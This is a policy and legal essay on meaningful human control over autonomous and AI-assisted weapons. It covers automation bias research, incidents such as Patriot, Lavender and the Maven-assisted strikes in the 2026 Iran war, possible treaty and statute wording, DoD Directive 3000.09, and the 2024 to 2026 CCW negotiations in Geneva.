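The aircraft task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

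Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* compares the human share of a decision predicted by their formula with the share people actually had and how responsible they felt. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them how a machine had classified the item. Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and the rest had harder ones. Each student worked with two machines, one that was right 87 per cent of the time and another that was right 69 per cent.

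| Student's own information | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

People had less influence when the machine was better, and they noticed it. The most surprising result is in the last row, where students with poor information had almost four times the best share of influence. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overrated their own ability. The students scored 2.0 on a scale of how well people tell good items from bad, but would have scored 2.3 by simply obeying the light. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that people can influence decisions substantially and make them worse.

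Professionals also make both kinds of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent.

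Effects were much smaller in other studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These readers had given an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway. Because the results vary so much, an army cannot rely on a figure from medicine and would have to test its own officers on its own software.

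Simple remedies have a mixed record. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an artificial sorting task in which people working alone got 4 per cent of certain items wrong. With wrong advice on the same items, the error rate was 35 per cent, and it was still 32 per cent among people warned about AI errors. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, showing people the machine's reasoning usually helps more, although in some studies it made no difference or made people more inclined to agree with the machine.

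### Whether influence fades or collapses

Douer and Meyer tested only two levels of machine accuracy. Their averages look like a gradual decline, but they cannot show whether there is a sudden drop between the two levels.

*Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to respond to each one, and software offered them either all six possible responses or only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated their own responsibility. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but those with one option felt much less responsible.

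Felt responsibility therefore dropped sharply when people had no real choice, which fits the idea of a natural boundary at zero. But the study measured what people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. With about 70 people in each group, it could also have missed a slight decline between six options and two. The participants with only one option made the best decisions, because the software never removed the right one.

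There may be another break earlier. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance while the machine worked, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it failed. The harm seemed most likely once machines went beyond helping people analyse information and began helping to select an action. This gives some support to treating a program that proposes targets differently from one that only displays images. It does not help in choosing a minimum number of seconds, because the break lies between two kinds of software.

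Machine reliability seems to have a more gradual effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Suppose one targeting program is wrong in 20 of every 100 recommendations and its officers catch half of the mistakes, so 10 wrongful strikes go ahead. A more accurate program is wrong in only 2 of every 100, but its officers are inattentive and catch one mistake in ten, so on average 1.8 wrongful strikes go ahead. The second arrangement is safer even though its officers contribute far less.

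According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with a machine than without it when the machine is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. This reliability threshold helps an army decide whether to use a machine, but it is not a minimum for human control.

A person's attention can also change from one task to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervising AI agents fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds for targeting, an officer who is alert after a bad recommendation may be much less alert two targets later.

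Review time matters most for the argument from one-second steps, but there is little evidence on it. None of the military experiments varied review time alone. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with hidden features of the aircraft. Some of the best evidence comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, examined tiredness, a related pressure. Tiredness did not change how much people used automatic cues, but it made them more confident in their false alarms.

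Better experiments could show in more detail how review time affects the share of wrongful recommendations that officers stop. Suppose an army found that its officers stop 60 per cent when they have a minute for each recommendation, and 40 per cent when they have 20 seconds. The shorter review would then let through 200 more strikes for every 1,000 wrongful recommendations. The army would still not know whether stopping 40 per cent is enough, because that depends on how bad the wrongful strikes that go ahead are, what harm a delay would do, and what the army owes the people it might kill.

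A sudden drop in the curve would not settle this either. If officers' performance fell steeply when they had less than 30 seconds, that would be a good reason to give them at least 30 seconds. But they might still miss half of the mistakes with 30 seconds, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Patriot, Lavender and the Iran war

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include a 2004 British Ministry of Defence report, describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's systems for tracking aircraft and recognising friendly ones made errors, and the established practice was to default to the automatic settings. The crews therefore deferred to the system partly because their organisation had taught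 them to, rather than because of individual bias alone.

People have also caused disasters by overruling a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The crew had a great deal of influence over the attack and used it badly under extreme stress.

The facts about Lavender are disputed. Press reports in 2024 described it as an Israeli program that proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, says that officers approved such recommendations in as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic, and did not examine the system's reasoning. The Israeli army rejected the reports in a statement that the Guardian published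 in April 2024. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, that the army did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was how many mistakes to tolerate, and somebody made it before any officer saw a name. Records of review times and refusals could show who is right, but none are public.

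The scale of AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war is clearer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, and about 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

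This pace does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a simple condition for proper review:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the total time the reviewers have. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours of review, which 14 officers could complete in one 12-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all of them in less than six hours. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began.

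There is some reason to worry about C, however. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. Most of those 2,000 were probably not reviewing targets, but a staff of 20 has few people to spare for checking the software's work.

The gravest known case is the American airstrike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final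 decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's role remained unresolved.

Even if Petraeus is right, we can infer little about control from this, because the officer in the approval case also makes the final decision. An inquiry would have to establish what the officer could see, how long they had, whether anyone had checked the site independently, and how often people in that post refused a recommendation.

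### How practice can lower the standard

Air defence crews have worked with automated weapons for decades, because incoming missiles leave little time to react. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that developing, testing and using these systems has gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations and set a bad precedent for what counts as such control. The study draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and on well-known failures, including one in January 2020, when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

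This evidence cannot show how much influence a typical operator has. A catalogue of systems does not describe how their crews behave, and famous failures are by definition unusual. The claim about precedent is more convincing, because small losses of control can add up unnoticed, as with the headquarters that keeps shortening its review times.

If control has declined over the decades, that is also a problem for Horowitz and Scharre's appeal to long-standing practice, because a definition that fits current practice accepts the decline. An army whose officers once stopped 60 per cent of wrongful recommendations and now stop 40 per cent could call the lower figure normal, and a rival could cite it as the accepted standard.

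## How each view would be written into law

Lawmakers who don't want an army to set its own standard could write a figure into the law, such as two minutes of review for each strike. They could also require "enough" review and let others decide later what was enough.

### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as when they forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A law against driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides most of its content afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but standards take more work each time they apply because people have to guess how a court would interpret them. Rules therefore usually take less work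 overall when similar situations come up often.

Decisions to approve strikes can be very frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 10,000 more hours to negotiate than a standard but saves half an hour of legal advice on each strike. It would make up for the extra negotiating time after 20,000 strikes, which would take less than two months at the pace of the 2026 Iran war. But this assumes that the rule leads to the right decisions, and its drafters may not have foreseen the weapons it will apply to. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Republican senator Mike Rounds predicted that any policy on military AI would be outdated within six months.

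The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the question of whether control is a threshold or a matter of degree. "Control must be meaningful" is a standard that sets a threshold, because the verdict is yes or no. A requirement of two minutes of review in open country and ten in a city is a rule that treats control as a matter of degree.

A standard also depends on who applies it. Courts regularly decide what counts as careless driving, but often the only body that reviews an attack is the army that carried it out. If the requirement is vague, that army can decide what it means.

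### Five ways to draft the clause

Each account of control suggests a different kind of clause. The wording in this table is invented.

| Form | Account of control | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Threshold | No state may use an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control. |
| Appropriate level | Matter of degree, with a level that depends on context | States shall ensure an appropriate level of human control over every use of force. |
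| Required measures | Separate minimums | Before each strike, a person who may refuse it shall review evidence about the target for at least two minutes, and shall be able to stop the weapon until impact. |
| Factors to weigh | Compensation | Whether control is sufficient depends on the person's influence, knowledge, time and authority, and on the risk to civilians, weighed together. |
| Minimum with a rising duty | Matter of degree with a required minimum | Every attack requires a person who can judge whether it is lawful and has the power and authority to prevent it. The greater the risk to civilians, the more information, time and means of intervention that person must have. |

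To test these clauses, suppose a government cites the person in each of the four cases as proof that it has complied. On most of the accounts so far, this proof should be enough in the area case but not in the other three, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject it in the area case too.

The ban does not cover the approval case, because a weapon that needs an officer's approval for every strike is not an autonomous weapon system. It also does not cover the no-recall case if people aimed the missile themselves. In the no-authority case, the government can point to a working abort button, and a court would have to decide whether control is "meaningful" without permission to press it. A strict court might wrongly apply the ban to the area commander, who cannot review individual strikes. Extending the ban to all weapons would bring in the approval case, but the ban's scope would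 then depend entirely on how courts interpret "meaningful".

Human Rights Watch argues that only a ban on using fully autonomous weapons can guarantee human control, and notes that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is harder to draft than the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which covers mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. An inspector can check for that design by examining the mine. Human control depends partly on whether an officer understood the target, which an inspector cannot learn by examining a missile.

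The duty to ensure an appropriate level of human control covers all four cases, because it applies to every use of force. However, the government chooses the level, so it can say that 20 seconds is appropriate in a fast war, or that an operator doesn't need a right to refuse because a general has already considered the attack. Few people will be wrongly found in breach of the duty, but unless an outside body can overrule the government, few will be found in breach at all.

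The required measures rightly exclude the approving officer, who has neither the evidence nor the time. They also rightly exclude the watching commander, who cannot stop the missile, and the operator who may not refuse. But they wrongly exclude the area commander and every artillery crew, because nobody can stop a shell in flight. A drafter could fix this by requiring review before each attack rather than each strike, and by requiring the ability to stop the weapon only until launch. The area commander would then pass, but so would a commander who sent the same weapon over a city for 30 hours.

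States proposed a longer list of elements in their submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. As Zamani reports for the Lieber Institute, humans would need enough information and the ability to:

- exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires;
- limit the weapon's tasks and targets;
- restrict the duration, area and scale of its use;
- change its mission;
- interrupt or deactivate it.

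Zamani points out that it is unclear whether the element about judgement refers to existing law or to new rules. If it refers to existing law, it adds nothing. Zamani also objects that the list mixes legal compliance with technical features and makes little allowance for differences between systems. For example, a munition that cannot return after launch raises different problems from software that plans a whole operation.

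If the law uses a list of factors, the area commander gets credit for the empty ground and the short flight. But the no-recall commander may also be able to make up for having no influence with perfect knowledge and senior rank. The operator in the no-authority case could likewise rely on a good understanding of the attack and a working button. Judges often make a list of factors more definite by deciding cases, and over time they can rule out such results. But few targeting decisions reach a court, so armies might wait decades for this guidance.

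The minimum with a rising duty gives the expected answer in all four cases. The area commander meets the standard because he or she can judge the attack before launch and may call it off, and the risk to civilians is low, so the clause requires little more. The other three fail: the approving officer sees too little to judge the strike, the watching commander is unable to stop it, and the operator isn't authorized to stop it. These results are weaker support for the clause than they seem, because it lists exactly the gaps that the cases illustrate. An army could still claim that one more photograph lets the approving officer judge whether a strike is lawful.

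Under this clause, a court might also condemn someone wrongly. Suppose a ship's crew has four seconds to react to an object that could be a missile or a light aircraft. Nobody on board can judge whether firing is lawful, but waiting could kill the crew. A court could avoid condemning the captain by looking at the earlier decision to switch on the ship's automatic defences, if the captain knew at the time what was likely to be flying nearby.

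### Directive 3000.09

The best-known official text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to judgement rather than control. It requires weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Because this requirement is about design, a weapon can meet it if its screens and controls make judgement possible, even if nobody exercises any. The weapon in the no-authority case could therefore comply, because only the operator's orders prevent them from using the button. A separate paragraph requires people who authorise or operate weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law, but it doesn't mention a right to refuse.

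The directive combines this standard with more definite procedural rules. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces can field them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers it. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

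This procedure gives the area case more scrutiny than the approval case. A new weapon that finds and attacks radars on its own needs both rounds of approval. A weapon that strikes only the targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither, even if the operator approves whatever a program proposes. The program may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and mines, and Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

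The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific group that a human selected, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and if the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the human chose. The article recommends that the Pentagon define such groups more tightly.

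Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think tank commentary on the 2012 version, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version did not change this. Its approval process for autonomous weapons would serve little purpose if a human had to select every weapon's target.

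The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025, but a revision is under way. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in July. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that it is possible to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" when needed. This definition is more concrete than "appropriate", but it doesn't require a human to do the monitoring.

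The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more definite in June 2026. Its draft defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require specific features, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate data and record how they selected targets. The approving officer's weapon could meet all of these requirements even if the officer did not have enough time, because none of them ensures it. The weapon in the area case would not meet the requirements if nobody could call it back.

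The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither version was law that summer. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the Senate bill stalled on 23 July when a motion to take it up was withdrawn.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have been more willing to commit to a fixed rule on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was a political position, not a treaty, and it did not define control. The Senate committee's draft is closer to a fixed rule. Liang reports that it would categorically prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

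A court settles the content of a standard after the event, which would be of little use after a nuclear war. This is a reason to prefer a fixed rule for nuclear launch, even though launch decisions are extremely rare and Kaplow's argument about frequency might seem to favour a standard. A fixed rule is also easier to write for nuclear launch than for ordinary strikes, because very few people can order a launch and a government gives up little by reserving the decision for them.

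Even under this rule, human involvement could be empty. Suppose an AI system reports that 200 missiles are coming, and a president has six minutes to respond and no other source of information. The president makes the final decision, as the rule requires, but is in much the same position as the officer in the approval case. AI could also choose the targets of a nuclear strike. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning this use of AI in a separate bill, but the committee did not include the ban.

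A rule can therefore specify who makes the decision without ensuring that they know enough to make it. A second rule could require warning from two independent sensors before a president considers a launch. The president would then have something to check the AI's report against, but might lose time if one sensor failed.

### "Solely" automated decisions

Data protection law shows how easily a simple threshold can be evaded. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If "solely" is read literally, a bank whose software refuses loans could pay a clerk to click "confirm" each time and then say that a human was involved.

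The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines, which said that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who always confirms the software's answer without influencing the result does not count. The authorities thus interpreted the rule as requiring something like the causal, epistemic and normative components, although its text mentions none of them.

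The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

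Similar reasoning would extend a law on autonomous weapons to strikes that a program recommends and an officer approves. If officers draw strongly on the program's recommendations, the recommendation would count as the decision to strike, even though an officer gives the final approval. This would close the main loophole in the ban. But reliance is a matter of degree, so the threshold would depend on how strongly officers rely on the program.

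Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether particular kinds of case count as meaningful involvement.

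This combination could suit a treaty on weapons. Governments could agree on a standard first and add rules as they learned more, such as a minimum review time for certain strikes. However, the power to add rules could also weaken the standard, since a minister could declare that a very brief review is enough. Clearer wording about human involvement also does not by itself mean stronger protection, since the Act permits more fully automated decisions than the GDPR does, as long as people can challenge them and ask for a human to intervene.

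The comparison with data protection has a limit. Someone wrongly refused a loan can complain and may get the money a month later, but a right to challenge a decision afterwards is worth much less to someone whose house was the target of a strike. A law on weapons therefore has to rely more on what happens before the attack.

### Why governments agreed on a vague phrase

Crootof argues that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" may be a strength, despite these difficulties. International law depends on the consent of states, which often find it easier to accept a vague principle first and work out the details later. They can agree that everyone has a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Similarly, governments that read "control" differently can all support the phrase.

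Crootof thinks that imprecise terms suit new technology because they can rule out extreme weapons without settling every detail in advance. States would gradually clarify what "meaningful human control" means through their legal reviews of new weapons. Replacing the phrase with a list of conditions can make the debate more productive, even though words in those conditions, such as "sufficient", are also vague.

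Agreeing on a phrase is worth less if it never leads states to agree on what it requires. The African Group of states, quoted in ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, said that the name for human control does not matter, because "what matters is the substance and standards of that control". Relying on practice to define what control requires is also risky if, as Bode and Watts argue, practice has been lowering the standard.

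Crootof argues that humanitarian law sets a "floor" that no interpretation of "meaningful human control" may fall below. But that floor does not guarantee any particular amount of human control.

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) examines the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and concludes that it is "far from clear" that the law demands a minimum of human control over weapons that keep learning. Such weapons might one day process far more information than a person can and cause less civilian harm without human approval. Hua therefore starts from the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test, under which the law requires no further human control during use if the weapon's compliance with humanitarian law is reasonably predictable. Hua would add that if armies can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, its compliance should be as predictable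 as possible.

This test produces results very different from those of the sample clauses. The area case would pass, because the commander can predict that the weapon will find no civilians. The approval case would also pass if the software were reliable enough, however little the officer contributed. This second result is acceptable if human control is only a way to prevent unlawful harm, but not if the people under attack are also owed a decision made by a person.

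Hua accepts that control over a weapon's effects is deeply embedded in humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice, for example, found in 1996 that nuclear weapons were "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate harm, partly because nobody can contain their effects in space or time. But an army can control a weapon's effects by testing it thoroughly and limiting where it flies, without a human judging every target. Negotiators who want a person to make that judgement would be safer saying so in the treaty than assuming existing law already requires it.

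Human rights law may also provide a minimum. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) examines how it intersects with humanitarian law in the case of autonomous weapons. Human rights law prohibits the arbitrary taking of life, and a lawyer could argue that a killing is arbitrary if no person considered the reasons for it. But both bodies of law apply in war, and a government could reply that a strike that complies with humanitarian law is not arbitrary. A treaty that stated the requirement directly would avoid this dispute too.

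A duty of human control would not determine who pays or goes to prison when something goes wrong. Even a well-informed operator may not have caused the harm wilfully, so a criminal court might convict nobody. Crootof would therefore make states liable for "war torts", so that victims could receive compensation without proof that anyone committed a crime. A treaty could combine this liability with any of the five clauses, and victims would not have to show how much control the operator had.

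## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

Governments in Geneva have been trying to combine several of these kinds of clause in a single text. In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the expert group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so delegates could discuss wording before agreeing on its legal force. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" from session to session.

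According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version of the text would have banned weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise control earlier and less directly. The chair also asked what should determine the "necessary amount and timing" of control, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. This wording makes control a matter of degree. By December 2025 human control was no longer part of the bans, and the text instead asked states to ensure it through a list of measures.

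### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS 2025), begins with a yes-or-no test. It covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Setting the parameters of the target does not count as intervention. The commander in the area case has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, despite telling it to look for radars. The officer in the approval case probably has not, because that officer approves each strike beforehand. SIPRI likewise notes that the text's description would not cover AI software that only supports targeting decisions.

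The word "identify" narrows the test. An earlier version required only that a weapon select and engage a target, and a few delegations insisted on adding identification, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Suppose an analyst identifies ten lorries as military and a drone chooses which one to hit. The drone selects and engages a target, but its owner could argue that it does not identify one.

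The bans also require a yes-or-no answer. One prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. But the answer depends on how well the commander can foresee and limit those effects. The draft takes the required level of foresight and control from humanitarian law, which sets no numerical standard.

The draft then states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, and that states should ensure it through measures that include:

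- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

Most of these are matters of degree with no required amount. A state that lets a weapon search for targets for 30 hours has limited its duration, and so has a state that allows 30 minutes. Any distinction between the two therefore has to come from the ban on unforeseeable effects. A commander can foresee what a radar-seeking weapon will do in an empty area for half an hour, but probably not what it will do over a city for more than a day.

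The area case satisfies all the measures even if nobody can recall the weapon, because the draft allows a self-destruct mechanism instead of an off switch. The no-authority case can also satisfy them, since the weapon's abort button works. The draft requires a human to assess the legal obligations but does not require that the person at the button can refuse, so the army could say a general made the assessment the day before. In the no-recall case, the watching commander is irrelevant because the measures concern the people responsible for using the weapon.

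The draft also asks states to reduce automation bias, one of the main dangers in the approval case. But the request applies only to autonomous weapons, so it probably does not protect anyone from an officer who approves whatever a program recommends.

### The July draft and the Red Cross's objections

The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Paragraph 32 kept the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and paragraph 36 covered human judgement and control. The main sentence apparently no longer included the word "context-appropriate". China later quoted what it called the original wording, which stated only that "human judgment and control" were needed. Norway said the draft made clear that this need not mean constant direct control.

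In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but objected to two gaps. One was that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects are military only because of how someone is using them. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to its route by noon, and a weapon sent to attack a troop transport could then hit a bus full of commuters.

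The draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed one covering any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording similar to the definition in the treaty on anti-personnel mines. It did so mainly because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

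Both proposals would replace some difficult judgements about the degree of human control with rules about targets, which an inspector can check more easily. But such rules would not ensure human control over attacks on permitted targets. For example, a weapon limited to attacking tanks could still strike one beside a crowded clinic.

### "Control and human judgment"

The expert group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The automatic transcripts published by the United Nations (2026), which are not official records, show that much of the argument was about word order. The chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment".

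In the original order, "human" can describe both judgement and control, but in the new order it describes only judgement. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be needed to comply with the law. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. This worry was reasonable, since Finland said later in the same meeting that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could call off an attack when a human no longer could.

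States had different reasons for preferring the original order. China regarded human control as the core of the provision and judgement as part of it. Sri Lanka wanted judgement first because war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge, and it feared that people would otherwise treat control as technical supervision. Belgium recalled that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for the many delegations that had first asked for meaningful human control.

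The chair's next sentence partly answered Pakistan by stating that human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly". But it added the condition "provided they determine", based on the anticipated effects, that the use will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan feared that this determination would substitute for control. A state could decide in good faith that its weapon would comply, and so meet the requirement even if it had little power to constrain the weapon. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, "an ability to act".

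This is a strong argument for separate minimums, because a commander gains no power to limit what the weapon does from a week of careful study.

Israel objected to the same condition for the opposite reason. It thought the words might require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which it said humanitarian law does not require. The United Kingdom pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires judgements about an attack's expected effects and military advantage. For states bound by that article, Israel's objection is hard to defend if Israel meant that nobody has to judge the particular attack. It is more convincing if Israel meant only that one judgement may cover several strikes, as in the area case.

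### Minimum baseline or optional measures

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that every autonomous weapon requires all of them, although the details vary. It acknowledged that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", such as a maximum area or flight time, but called them "a minimum baseline". The two claims are compatible because a law can require every commander to limit a weapon's flight time while letting the limit depend on the circumstances.

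Canada wanted context to determine "the level of control required" and denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted the list to begin "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh objected to this kind of approach, saying that words such as "can limit" would "risk turning essential safeguards into options". It also feared that accepting indirect control would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Sri Lanka warned that armies could cite the operational context to lower the threshold, and asked for "mandatory, inalienable baselines".

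Canada's position is reasonable for some measures. A ship's interceptor that explodes four seconds after launch gains little from a remote off switch. But if every measure is optional, a state can pick those that restrict it least. The ICRC wanted to keep the measures general, so that different weapons could satisfy them in different ways. The interceptor, for example, would satisfy a limit on duration because its flight is so short. However, a measure that almost any weapon can satisfy will exclude very few.

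If the measures require so little, military need alone does not explain why governments resisted making them compulsory. Some seem to have been more worried about creating a new legal duty. Australia called control and judgement a means of complying with humanitarian law rather than a separate obligation, and Israel took a similar view.

The United States was closer to the ICRC than this division suggests. It said that three measures are always necessary under the rules on attacks:

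- using the weapon within a responsible chain of command;
- assessing its anticipated effects;
- limiting civilian harm.

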